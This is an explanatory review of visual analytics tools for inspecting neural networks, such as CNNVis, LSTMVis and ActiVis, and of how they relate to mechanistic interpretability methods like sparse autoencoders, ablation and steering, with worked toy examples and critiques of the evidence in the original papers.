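# Visual analytics research on deep learning and its relation to mechanistic interpretability

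## What visual analytics is and how it approaches a neural network

Visual analytics is a way of analysing data through an interactive visual interface that combines computed summaries with human judgement. The computer counts, groups and ranks the data, and the person looks at the result, notices what seems odd and asks for a different view. Since about 2016, researchers who publish at the IEEE VIS conference have applied this method to neural networks, the trained programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. A network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose, so reading its source code explains very little. Systems such as CNNVis, LSTMVis, ActiVis, GAN Lab, Summit and ConceptViz display those numbers in a form that people can search. They are part of VIS4ML, visualization research meant to help people understand, build or repair machine learning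 models.

Another research community, mechanistic interpretability, also studies the internals of trained networks. Its members try to find the computations inside a network and test their findings by changing its internals. The field has developed largely separately from visual analytics.

The name "visual analytics" dates from the mid-2000s. According to *Walking the Path*, by Wong, Rose and colleagues, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States set up a research centre for the subject in 2004. A year later, a panel led by the centre published an agenda that defined the field as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". *Visual Analytics* (2010), a book chapter from the European research project VisMaster, narrows this broad definition by requiring automated analysis as well as interactive visualisations. The analyst can start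 by using an algorithm to fit a model to the data, then inspect and correct the model visually. Or she can start by exploring the data visually, then use automated analysis to confirm what she thinks she saw. Most work alternates between the two.

In that scheme, people use a model to understand data about something else, such as the climate or an attack on a computer network. In VIS4ML, they try to understand the model itself, and the data are what it produces internally when it runs.

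### A table of activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up the outputs of the previous layer, multiplied by learned weights, and passes the sum through a simple function. Its output for a given input to the network is called its activation. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* that anyone with a trained network can feed it an input and recover the activations at any layer. The activations for a set of inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron.

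Take an invented classifier that has to tell sheep from dogs, and three neurons from one of its layers:

| Photo | Label | Network's answer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | sheep | sheep | 0.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | sheep | sheep | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | sheep | dog | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | dog | dog | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | dog | dog | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
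| 6 | dog | sheep | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Each row is an instance, or one input example. An analyst might start by averaging each neuron over the two labels. Neuron 2 averages 2.7 on sheep and 1.3 on dogs, so it looks like a sheep detector. But when she sorts the table by neuron 2, photo 6, a dog, comes second from the top, and photo 3, a sheep, falls in the lower half. She filters the table to the network's wrong answers, which leaves only these two photos, and opens them to find a dog on a lawn and a sheep on a beach. Photos 1 and 2 show pasture, and photos 4 and 5 show living rooms. When she regroups the photos by whether they contain grass, she finds that neuron 2 tracks grass, averaging 3.9 on photos with it and 0.1 on those without.

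"Wrong answers" and "photos with grass" are subsets, which are groups of instances defined by a shared label, a shared phrase or some other rule. A person found the decisive subset, photos with grass, by looking at the pictures, because no column in the table recorded grass. The table does not show whether the network *uses* neuron 2 when it answers "sheep". Another neuron could also track grass, and the answer could depend only on that one.

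A spreadsheet would be enough for six photos and three neurons, but real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and test sets have many thousands of instances. In 1996, Ben Shneiderman proposed the older rule for designing a display, which was to show an overview and let people zoom in. VisMaster argues that an overview of a massive dataset can hide the interesting patterns, so people don't know where to zoom. Its replacement rule begins "Analyse first, show the important". For the sheep classifier, a tool would compute the gap between subsets for every neuron and list the neurons with the widest gaps first.

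Most of these tools then show the material in coordinated views, which are linked displays where a selection in one changes what the others show. Clicking on neuron 2 in a ranked list might bring up the photos that activate it most strongly in a second panel and its average activation for each subset in a third. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name for exploring language models, which has six such views.

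Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel, with one activation for each position. Researchers usually treat a channel as a single neuron and reduce its grid to one number, such as the maximum. This keeps the table manageable but loses the information about where in the image the filter responded.

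### Putting many dimensions on a flat map

A layer with 500 neurons produces 500 activations for each instance. These activations can serve as coordinates, making each instance a point in a 500-dimensional space. Researchers use dimensionality reduction to plot these points in two dimensions, aiming to keep instances with similar activations close together.

Some distortion is unavoidable, because 501 points can all be the same distance apart in 500 dimensions, but only three can on a sheet of paper. The methods differ in what they distort.

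The two dimensionality reduction methods most common in this literature are t-SNE and UMAP. For each point, t-SNE converts distances into neighbour weights, which are high for the closest few points and nearly zero for the rest. It then moves the points on the map until the weights there match the original ones as closely as possible. This mostly preserves neighbourhoods, but not the distances between far-apart clusters or the clusters' size or density, so a tight group and a loose one can appear equally wide. Hohman and colleagues add that the axes of such a map may mean nothing, and that t-SNE is sensitive to its settings.

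UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting graph, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. It too is reliable mainly for showing which points are near each other. Li and colleagues write that UMAP preserves global structure as well as local relationships, but they do not test this on their own map. In practice the large-scale arrangement depends a good deal on the settings and the points' starting positions. It seems safest to treat closeness on either kind of map as a reason to compare the points' original activations, and to infer nothing from the width of the gap between two clusters.

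### How a VIS paper comes about

IEEE VIS is the main academic conference on visualization, and its 2026 edition takes place in Boston in November. The series began in 1990, according to IEEE VIS's *area model*, the page that sorts submissions by topic. One of the conference's six current areas, "Analytics & Decisions", invites work on analyzing, understanding, explaining and steering learned models. According to IEEE VIS's *Papers* call, full papers appear in a special issue of the journal *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* (TVCG), so a "VIS paper" and a "TVCG paper" are often the same thing.

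Papers that present a system usually follow the same stages. The researchers begin with need-finding: they interview potential users, or meet them regularly over months, to learn what they do now and where they get stuck. They turn the findings into a list of tasks or design goals, such as "compare activations between two subsets". Then they build the system and justify each view by the goal it serves. Finally, they present evidence that the system is useful. This may include a usage scenario (a walk-through they write themselves), a case study (a session in which an expert works on a real problem), or a user study (in which several participants follow a set protocol).

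ConceptViz follows this outline with some deviations. Li and colleagues list six tasks, but they drew them from the research literature and existing tools rather than from interviews. Two domain experts carried out the two usage scenarios they report, so the distinction between scenario and case study is less clear than the definitions suggest. Their user study had 12 participants, all computer science students with some experience of language model research, three of whom had worked on explaining AI systems.

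Reviewing norms help explain why evidence of this size can be enough. Each submission gets at least three reviewers and, if it survives the first round, a second check after revision. But IEEE VIS also tells reviewers in its *Review Instructions* that innovative work may not manage to validate all of its contributions, and that they should not favour "work with the fewest flaws". So a system can be published as a new way of looking at something, with only partial proof that it helps anyone. Researchers in the field have criticized how thin that proof often is.

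### Mechanistic interpretability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from other work on explaining AI by what researchers try to explain. A lot of earlier research tried to explain why a model made one particular decision, for example with a heatmap over the pixels of an image. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems. They break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. If a test fails, they revise the hypothesis or divide the network differently. Some researchers instead start with a concept they care about and search for the part of the network that represents it. The paper cites one strange result, in which a small network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, by using Fourier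 transforms, a signal-processing technique that nobody would use for such sums by hand.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a group of features, with the connections between them, that together carry out one recognizable computation. For example, a circuit might connect detectors for wheels and windows to a detector for cars.

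Early researchers started with single neurons and found that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. A network would benefit from representing far more features than it has neurons. If most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store them as overlapping directions, because two features that share a neuron will rarely be present at the same time. As a result, a high activation in one neuron doesn't identify a single feature.

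If neuron 2 in the table of sheep and dogs also responds to, say, brick walls, sorting by it won't isolate grass, and a tool that shows neurons one at a time has the wrong columns.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to compute better columns. It is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. In the form that Li and colleagues give, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

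$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are tables of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets, and $f$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero, either by penalizing the sum of the feature strengths or by limiting how many features can be active.

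A toy case with two neurons and three features shows what this achieves. Grass appears in the activations as (1, 0), wool as (0, 1) and brick as (1, 1). The columns of $W_{dec}$ are these three directions, and $b_{dec}$ is zero. The rows of $W_{enc}$ are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), with offsets 0, 0 and −2.

- For a photo with activations $x$ = (2, 0), the encoder computes (2, −2, 2), adds the offsets to get (2, −2, 0), and ReLU leaves $z$ = (2, 0, 0). Only grass is active, and the decoder returns (2, 0).
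- For a photo with $x$ = (2, 2), the encoder computes (0, 0, 4), and the offsets bring this to $z$ = (0, 0, 2). Only brick is active, and the decoder returns (2, 2).

Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 in both photos, but the features differ. The SAE gives brick for the activations (2, 2), though $z$ = (2, 2, 0), grass and wool together, would have reproduced them just as exactly. It gives brick because training favors one active feature over two. That rests on an assumption about how networks store things, and brick would be the wrong answer for a photo of a sheep in a field. An SAE's features are therefore hypotheses that still need checking.

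Real SAEs are much larger. Each SAE behind ConceptViz takes the 2,304 numbers that describe a piece of text at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and rewrites them as 16,384 features. Google trained one for each of the model's 26 layers. Nobody can read through that many features one by one, so this is an obvious problem for visualization researchers to work on.

### Changing the network to test an idea

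Sorting and filtering can show that a neuron or feature correlates with grass. To find out whether the network relies on that neuron or feature, researchers intervene by changing an internal value during a run and watching the output. They commonly do this in three ways.

Ablation removes the value, usually by setting it to zero. If neuron 2 drops to zero on photo 6, the dog on the lawn, and the answer changes from "sheep" to "dog", then neuron 2 contributed to the mistake. Patching replaces the value with one from another run, for instance the 0.1 that neuron 2 had on photo 4, a dog indoors. This is often a fairer test, because zero may be a value that the neuron hardly ever takes, and a network in an unfamiliar state can fail for reasons unrelated to grass. Steering strengthens a feature by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations:

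$$x' = x + \alpha\, d$$

where $d$ is the feature's column in $W_{dec}$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. If steering a supposed plant feature makes a language model write about plants, that supports the label, though a strong enough push in almost any direction will change the text somehow.

Visual analytics and mechanistic interpretability developed largely separately for most of a decade, even though they seemed well suited to each other. VIS researchers had interactive tools for browsing thousands of activations, and mechanistic interpretability researchers had thousands of features to browse and ways to test what those features did. A few people have worked in both fields. Martin Wattenberg, for example, co-wrote both the review by Sharkey and colleagues and a 2018 TVCG article on drawing the structure of deep learning models, which IEEE VIS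 lists as a best paper. The separation raises the questions of why it happened and what each field could usefully take from the other.

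## How CNNVis and LSTMVis made hidden units inspectable

A hidden unit is a neuron between a network's input and output whose activation has no labeled meaning. CNNVis and LSTMVis, both from 2016, were among the first systems for searching the hidden units of networks with hundreds of units per layer. CNNVis groups the neurons of an image classifier and shows which image classes activate each group. LSTMVis finds the units that stay active while the network processes a phrase the user picks.

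This work began with a simpler tool from Tzeng and Ma's *Opening the Black Box* (2005), which drew a small network as nodes and links whose colors and widths depended on the input the user selected. Tzeng and Ma also removed four hidden nodes that looked unimportant, which reduced the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%. But their drawings quickly became cluttered. Even a spam filter with 82 input nodes and 100 hidden nodes has 8,200 links between those two layers.

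Later researchers dealt with the clutter in two ways, which *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (2017) calls point-based and network-based. Point-based methods draw dots without links. For example, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used dimensionality reduction to map both inputs and neurons in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. Such a map has room for many neurons but doesn't show how they connect. CNNVis is network-based, so it had to show the links and still fit on a screen.

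### How CNNVis condenses a network

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) treats a convolutional network as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links that never loop back. Each neuron is a node, and each link has a weight. CNNVis condenses this graph before drawing it.

It first divides the layers into groups, ending each group at a pooling layer, which shrinks the image by summarizing small patches. Users see one representative layer per group and can expand the rest. Within a layer, CNNVis then clusters neurons that respond to the same classes. For each neuron $n$ and class $c$, it averages the neuron's activation $a_n$ over the $N_c$ training images $s_1, \ldots, s_{N_c}$ in that class:

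$$\bar{a}_n(c) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} a_n(s_j)$$

With ten classes, each neuron is represented by ten average activations, one per class, and a standard clustering algorithm groups neurons with similar averages. Liu and colleagues assume that neurons with similar activations have similar roles, but a wheel detector and a road detector could be grouped together because both would average high on cars and trucks and low on cats. Users can correct the clusters by hand, as one expert did when he found a neuron for color patches among neurons for black-and-white patterns.

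Each cluster appears as a large rectangle, which users can fill with either image patches or a grid. For the patches, CNNVis finds the five that activate each neuron most strongly and displays the top one, at a larger size if the neuron is more important. The grid has a row for each neuron and a column for each class, with cells colored by the class averages. An algorithm reorders the rows so that similar neurons are next to each other.

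CNNVis also condenses the links between clusters. For each pair of clusters in neighboring layers, it averages the positive and negative weights separately. If four links have weights of 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.4, a single average would be zero, as if the clusters had no connection. The separate averages are 0.4 and −0.4. CNNVis then takes the strongest average, collects others of similar strength, and looks for sets of input clusters that all connect to the same output clusters. It draws each set's links as one bundle and repeats the process until only weak links remain.

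Liu and colleagues had first tried a standard method that bundles lines by their geometry. The experts who tested it found it unhelpful because they wanted to see links with similar weights together, especially large weights. Tzeng and Ma had pointed out that a large weight doesn't always matter, because a small weight in the next layer can cancel its effect, so they multiplied the weights along each path. But the links in CNNVis represent one layer's weights at a time.

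### Comparing networks of different sizes

Six deep learning researchers, three of them co-authors of the paper, advised on CNNVis over twelve months and met with its developers every two weeks. One of the six contributed BaseCNN, a network with ten convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, whose neurons each receive input from the whole previous layer. BaseCNN classifies images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photos in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. The team used 50,000 photos for training and 10,000 for testing.

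Another of the experts used CNNVis to study how a network's depth and width affect what it learns. He compared BaseCNN with six variants:

| Network | Convolutional layers | Neurons per layer, relative to BaseCNN | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaseCNN | 10 | 1 | 11.33% |
| ShallowCNN | 7 | 1 | 11.94% |
| DeepCNN | 20 | 1 | 14.77% |
| BaseCNN×4 | 10 | 4 | 12.33% |
| BaseCNN×2 | 10 | 2 | 11.47% |
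| BaseCNN×0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 12.61% |
| BaseCNN×0.25 | 10 | 0.25 | 17.39% |

To judge the upper layers, he looked for "impure" clusters, whose most strongly activating image patches come from different classes. All the clusters in BaseCNN's top convolutional layer looked pure. When he examined automobiles and trucks, he found many more impure clusters in ShallowCNN, and he concluded that too little depth makes similar classes hard to separate. But the two networks' error rates differ by only 0.61 percentage points, or 61 test photos. The fully connected layers can presumably separate many of the classes that the convolutional layers leave mixed, so purity seems a rough guide to accuracy at best.

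In DeepCNN the expert noticed several consecutive layers with almost entirely positive weights. The inputs to these layers come from ReLUs, so they are never negative, and positive weights turn them into positive sums, which the next ReLU passes through unchanged. Each such layer is therefore close to linear, and a stack of linear layers can't compute anything that a single one couldn't. This explains well why the extra layers didn't help, but less well why the error rose by more than three points. The expert suggested that redundant layers can also make learning less effective.

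BaseCNN×4 had a loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) of 0.04 on the training photos and 0.51 on the test photos, a sign that it had fitted quirks of its training data. In its lower layers, the expert found several neurons with the same image patch and very similar activations. CNNVis groups similar neurons by design, so duplicates within one cluster prove little. The comparison with BaseCNN, whose lower layers showed less duplication, is better evidence. The expert said the display could help him decide which layers to narrow, which an error rate doesn't show. Liu and colleagues don't report a trial in which he narrowed only those layers.

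The expert had also recognized the overfitting from the loss figures before he looked for signs of it in CNNVis. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023), a review of 52 VIS4ML papers, cites this work as a case of experts using a tool to confirm what they already knew.

### A training run that stopped learning

The main evidence for CNNVis as a diagnostic tool comes from a problem its user hadn't been able to solve. The expert who contributed BaseCNN had changed its output function and replaced its loss function with hinge loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the class the network predicted. Training stalled at a loss of about 2.0, far from good accuracy.

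He loaded a snapshot of the stalled network into CNNVis and colored the links by how much their weights were changing. The links below the top two layers were barely visible, which meant their weights had almost stopped changing. When he colored the links by the weights themselves, the overwhelming majority were negative. He switched to the activation grids and found some blank, because the neurons had zero activation on every class. The proportion of such neurons rose from lower to higher layers.

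These observations are related. Suppose a neuron receives inputs of 2 and 1 through weights of −0.5 and −0.3. The sum is −1.3, which the ReLU turns into zero. Training changes a weight according to how a small adjustment to it affects the output. Here, an adjustment that raised the sum to −1.29 would still give zero, so training leaves the weight unchanged, and the neuron can keep outputting zero for the rest of training.

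The expert added batch normalization, which rescales the values entering each ReLU across a batch of images so that they are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained and reached an error rate of 9.43%. He said he had earlier spent a long time printing debugging information during training and had given up.

This is stronger evidence than the comparisons of size, because the expert worked out a mechanism, made a change that should counteract it, and got the result he expected. But the drop in error from BaseCNN's 11.33% to 9.43% doesn't measure what CNNVis contributed, because batch normalization often improves networks that train normally, and Liu and colleagues don't report adding it to BaseCNN with the original loss function. Subramonyam and Hullman misread the result when they describe the fix as "lowering model error by 9%", since 9.43% is the error that remained afterwards.

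### What class averages hide

Neuron 2 in the sheep classifier tracked grass, but class averages made it look like a sheep detector. The top image patches in CNNVis might reveal this, since the three photos that activate the neuron most strongly all contain grass. But CNNVis didn't let an analyst load photo 6 and inspect its activations to find out why the network called it a sheep.

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) identified this limit in *ACTIVIS*. Earlier tools, such as an interactive diagram that Adam Harley built in 2015, showed how a network responds to a chosen input, but they couldn't handle large datasets or complex models. CNNVis could handle more data partly because it averaged over inputs, but this meant it couldn't show how the network responds to a single input. Kahng and colleagues' system, ActiVis, shows single inputs and groups of inputs in the same view.

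In the final version of their paper, Liu and colleagues list other limits. The grid of class averages becomes hard to read beyond about 100 classes, and the widely used ImageNet collection has more than 1,000. The experts needed one or two hours to learn the system, and two of them initially mistook a cluster of neurons for a single neuron. CNNVis also can't display a network with loops, which ruled out the recurrent networks that many researchers were then using for text.

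### Selecting cells in LSTMVis

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time, where a token may be a word, a character or a musical chord. After each token it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, using the new token $x_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t,\ h_{t-1})$$

An LSTM is a recurrent network with a modified update that holds information over longer stretches. Here, a cell means one number in the LSTM's state. The table of activations now has one row per token and one column per cell, and the order of the rows matters.

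*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) built on static plots by Andrej Karpathy and colleagues that showed individual cells responding to open parentheses or to the start of a web address. Researchers still had to find such cells among hundreds of others. Strobelt and colleagues first tried the overview-first approach, with projections and summary statistics of all the cells, but on large datasets these revealed few interpretable patterns. In LSTMVis, the user supplies an example instead.

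The display plots each cell as a line that rises and falls along the text. The user marks a range of tokens, from position $a$ to position $b$, and sets a threshold $\ell$. LSTMVis then selects every cell that stays at or above the threshold for the whole range:

$$S_1 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of cell $c$ after token $t$. The user can also require a cell's value to be below the threshold just before the range ($h_{a-1,c} < \ell$), just after it ($h_{b+1,c} < \ell$), or both.

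Strobelt and colleagues illustrate the selection with the phrase "a little prince", which has "of" before it and a full stop after it. That makes five tokens. With invented values for four cells, the table might look like this:

| Cell | of | a | little | prince | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
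| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The user marks "a little prince" and sets the threshold to 0.3. Cell 3 drops to 0.2 at "little", below the threshold, so $S_1$ = {1, 2, 4}. Requiring cells to be off at "of" removes cell 2, and also requiring them to be off at the full stop removes cell 4, leaving only cell 1. This cell switches on when the phrase begins and off when it ends, so the user might guess that it tracks noun phrases.

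The result depends on the threshold. With no conditions on neighboring tokens, a threshold of 0.5 selects cells 1 and 2, and a threshold of 0.6 selects none. The rule also excludes any cell that marks a phrase with a strongly negative value, because only high values count as "on".

### Searching for the same pattern elsewhere

One phrase is weak evidence for a guess about noun phrases, since cell 1 might instead respond to fairy tales or to short words. LSTMVis therefore searches the rest of the text for ranges that would give a similar set of cells. For each candidate range, it uses the same rule to compute the set $S_2$ of cells that stay on throughout. It ranks candidates by how many cells they share with the original selection, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. It breaks ties in favor of the candidate with fewer additional cells, and then by the length of the range.

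Suppose the original selection is cells {1, 2, 4}. A range with exactly those cells ranks first. A range with {1, 2, 3, 4} ranks second because it shares all three but adds one, and a range with only {1, 2} ranks below it because it shares just two. Matches can be longer or shorter than the original phrase. To save time on texts of over a million tokens, LSTMVis considers only ranges where a minimum number of the selected cells are on.

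The user sees the top 50 matches, one per row, and can color the words by annotations such as part of speech. Her guess gains support if the matches are mostly noun phrases, but she needs a new one if they are all sentences about princes.

### Parentheses, newspaper text and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried LSTMVis on an artificial language of parentheses and digits, where they knew what the network had to learn. Parentheses always match, nest at most four deep, and enclose digits that give the current depth, as in "(1(22)1)". They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells to predict the next symbol. When they selected the start of a stretch at depth four, several cells stayed on, and LSTMVis found matches in other depth-four stretches of varying lengths.

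The test shows that the selection rule can find cells that track depth when they exist. It reveals little new about networks, because a network can't predict the digits well without tracking depth somewhere, and earlier research had already shown that LSTMs can learn simple languages of this kind.

For real text, LSTMVis uses a two-layer LSTM with 650 cells, trained to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank. The collection includes grammatical annotations, but the network was not given them. Selecting "a very marked improvement" and requiring that the cells switch off at "improvement" returned only other noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting from "has invited" returned verb phrases.

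Two hand-picked phrases can't establish a general pattern, and Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool can't confirm or refute this kind of hypothesis. So they computed $S_1$ outside the tool for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the text. They plotted the sets using principal component analysis, which reduces data to the directions in which they vary most. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate groups.

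The plot covers far more phrases than the two examples, so it is better evidence that the cells carry grammatical information. But Strobelt and colleagues don't say how accurately the sets predict the phrase type, or test a simpler explanation. English noun phrases often start with words like "the" and "a", and verb phrases with words like "has" and "was". Cells that respond to these small words and stay active for a while could produce some of the same separation without representing phrases.

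Single cells with a clear meaning were rare in text, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. They were easier to find in music. In an LSTM trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, some cells switched on at the start of a familiar chord progression and off when it resolved. Selecting a set of cells, as LSTMVis does, partly helps when no single cell represents a phrase. But it can't separate two properties that share the same cells, a problem sparse autoencoders later tried to solve.

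A researcher outside the team used LSTMVis to debug a network he had trained on a DNA sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs to predict where proteins bind. He noticed that one layer used very few of its available cells and that another had artifacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. Strobelt and colleagues say these findings informed his next experiments but give no before-and-after results.

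LSTMVis went online in June 2016. About 5,600 people visited the site in its first week, but over 300 days only about 10% of users tried the demo, and most of those used only the datasets from the introductory video. About 95 people copied the code to modify it, which is probably a better measure of serious interest than the visitor count.

### Whether the network uses what a cell tracks

Suppose that cell 1 switches on for every noun phrase in the corpus and for nothing else. The network might still ignore it when predicting the next word. In the language models that Strobelt and colleagues describe, the probabilities for the next word come from the hidden state:

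$$p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

$W$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If every weight for cell 1 in $W$ is close to zero, the cell has almost no direct effect on the predicted next word, even if its activity closely tracks noun phrases. It could still affect predictions indirectly by changing the network's later states.

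LSTMVis can't distinguish these possibilities because it uses only the values of the cells over time. This lets it work with many kinds of network, but it doesn't examine $W$ or rerun the network with a changed cell. Ablating cell 1 would show whether the predictions after noun phrases depend on it. Tzeng and Ma had tried something similar in 2005 by removing hidden nodes, but neither CNNVis nor LSTMVis let users switch a unit off.

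## How ActiVis compares activations across groups of inputs

ActiVis is a visual analytics system built at Facebook for its engineers who train neural networks. It shows the average activations for a group of inputs next to the activations for single inputs, so a user can check whether a puzzling input behaves like the rest of its group. Users can define the groups themselves, for instance as all the questions that contain "What is", whereas CNNVis averaged only over classes.

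The project began in April 2016, while Minsuk Kahng of Georgia Tech was working at Facebook. Two of his three co-authors were Facebook employees.

### Designing it with Facebook's engineers

Facebook's engineers trained their models on an internal platform, FBLearner Flow. A user could pick a ready-made workflow, fill in settings such as the location of the training data, and get back a trained model and its accuracy. According to Facebook's May 2016 post *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, more than 25% of its engineers used the platform, but fewer than 150 people had written workflows for it. So most users were training models that somebody else had designed.

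Kahng and colleagues held design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists from several teams. Some kept a collection of inputs they knew well and followed these through the model. This was easy with short texts but much harder with an article represented as a long list of numbers, such as its length and popularity. People who worked with such data often preferred to compare whole groups of inputs, such as articles on one topic.

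The team drew six design challenges from the sessions. Inputs came in many formats, and one model might use a post's text, its photos and information about its author. Training sets could have billions of rows. Models were often deep and complicated. They also varied so much that nobody would adopt a tool that needed special code for each one. Users wanted to define groups in many ways. They needed to examine single inputs and groups at the same time.

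The ActiVis team needed several attempts to show activations for groups and individual inputs together. The first version colored each neuron by its activation for one selected input, so users couldn't compare two inputs. Another version drew a dot for each group average and colored the background behind it for a selected input. But each dot has only one background, so this version also showed only one input at a time.

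The next version could show several inputs and groups, but it combined them with the diagram of the model, which was overwhelming for large models. Some engineers doubted that it would work for models unlike the one shown. Engineers also tended to care about only a few layers. The team therefore put the model's structure in one panel and the activations for a chosen layer in another.

### What the user sees

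The top panel shows the model's computation as a graph that runs from input on the left to output on the right. Dark rectangles represent operators, such as a convolution, and circles represent the data that pass between them. TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, had popularized a more compact drawing with operators as nodes and data as the lines between them. Kahng and colleagues gave the data their own nodes because users have to find a piece of data in the graph to see its activations, and the graph often has more than 100 nodes.

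Clicking a circle opens a matrix view, which shows the table of activations as shaded dots, with darker dots for stronger activations. Individual inputs and groups of inputs each have their own rows. The matrix starts with one row per class, and users can add groups by setting conditions on the inputs' text, numerical features, labels or predictions. They can also sort the columns by activation. For example, sorting by average activation for questions about locations makes it easier to spot individual questions that activate the same neurons.

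A condition can only use information that the dataset records, so "photos with grass" would not work in the sheep example. Text is more convenient than images because users can search it for a phrase.

A t-SNE map next to the matrix shows each input as a dot. When the user points at a group's row in the matrix, the map highlights that group's inputs, showing whether they are close together or scattered.

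A panel on the right shows each of the model's predictions as a small square, with correct predictions on the left and errors on the right for each class. The square's fill color shows the input's true class, and its border color shows the predicted class. Pointing at a square shows the input's text, and clicking it adds the input to the matrix as a row.

### Averaging over a group

ActiVis computes the group averages from two tables. $S$ has a row for each input and a column for each group, with a 1 if the input belongs to the group and a 0 otherwise. $A$ has a row for each input and a column for each neuron in the chosen layer. Multiplying the transpose of $S$ by $A$ adds up the activations within each group. Dividing by the number of inputs in group $k$, written $n_k$, gives the average for neuron $j$:

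$$M_{kj} = \frac{1}{n_k}\,(S^{T}A)_{kj} = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i S_{ik}A_{ij}$$

Here are four questions with invented activations for three neurons:

| Question | Group | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the diameter of a golf ball? | What is | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| What is an atom? | What is | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Who | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Who invented the telephone? | Who | 2 | 3 | 5 |

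The product is

$$S^{T}A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&4&0\\2&1&3\\2&3&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&0\\4&4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

and since each group has two members, halving it gives the averages:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\2&2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron 3 separates the groups, averaging 0 for "What is" and 4 for "Who". Neurons 1 and 2 average 2 in both groups, but their activations vary within the "What is" group. Neuron 1 is strongly active on the golf ball question, which asks for a number, and inactive on the atom question, which asks for a description. Neuron 2 does the opposite. Either neuron's activation could distinguish these two kinds of "What is" question, but the averages make both neurons look irrelevant.

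A measure of spread would reveal the problem, since the variance of neuron 1 is 4 in the "What is" group and 0 in the "Who" group. One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail about each neuron than its average, and the team tried variances and histograms. Others advised that analyzing neurons one at a time could be misleading, so the team added the t-SNE map instead. With enough questions, the two kinds of "What is" question would probably form separate clusters on the map, and the user could see that the group had split. She would still have to add some of the questions to the matrix to find which neurons were responsible.

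### Making it work on very large datasets

A model's developer connects it to ActiVis by adding three function calls to the training code, which then generates the data for the display. Others who train that model get a link to ActiVis with the results and don't have to write any code.

Saving every activation would take far too much space. *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis* (Mehta, Portillo and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 whose activations from ten experiments take up 350 gigabytes, and Facebook's datasets are far larger than CIFAR-10. Computing activations when a user asks for them is practical only for small datasets, so ActiVis computes them in advance for a few layers. The model's developer chooses the default layers, and users can select others in FBLearner Flow. This design follows what experts had told the team about their work, but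 ActiVis won't show a fault in a layer nobody selected.

Mehta and colleagues keep all the layers but compute activations only for inputs near the boundaries between classes, where most errors occur. One standard query they list for diagnosing a network compares average activations for correct and incorrect predictions within a class, and they cite ActiVis as one of the tools that use such averages.

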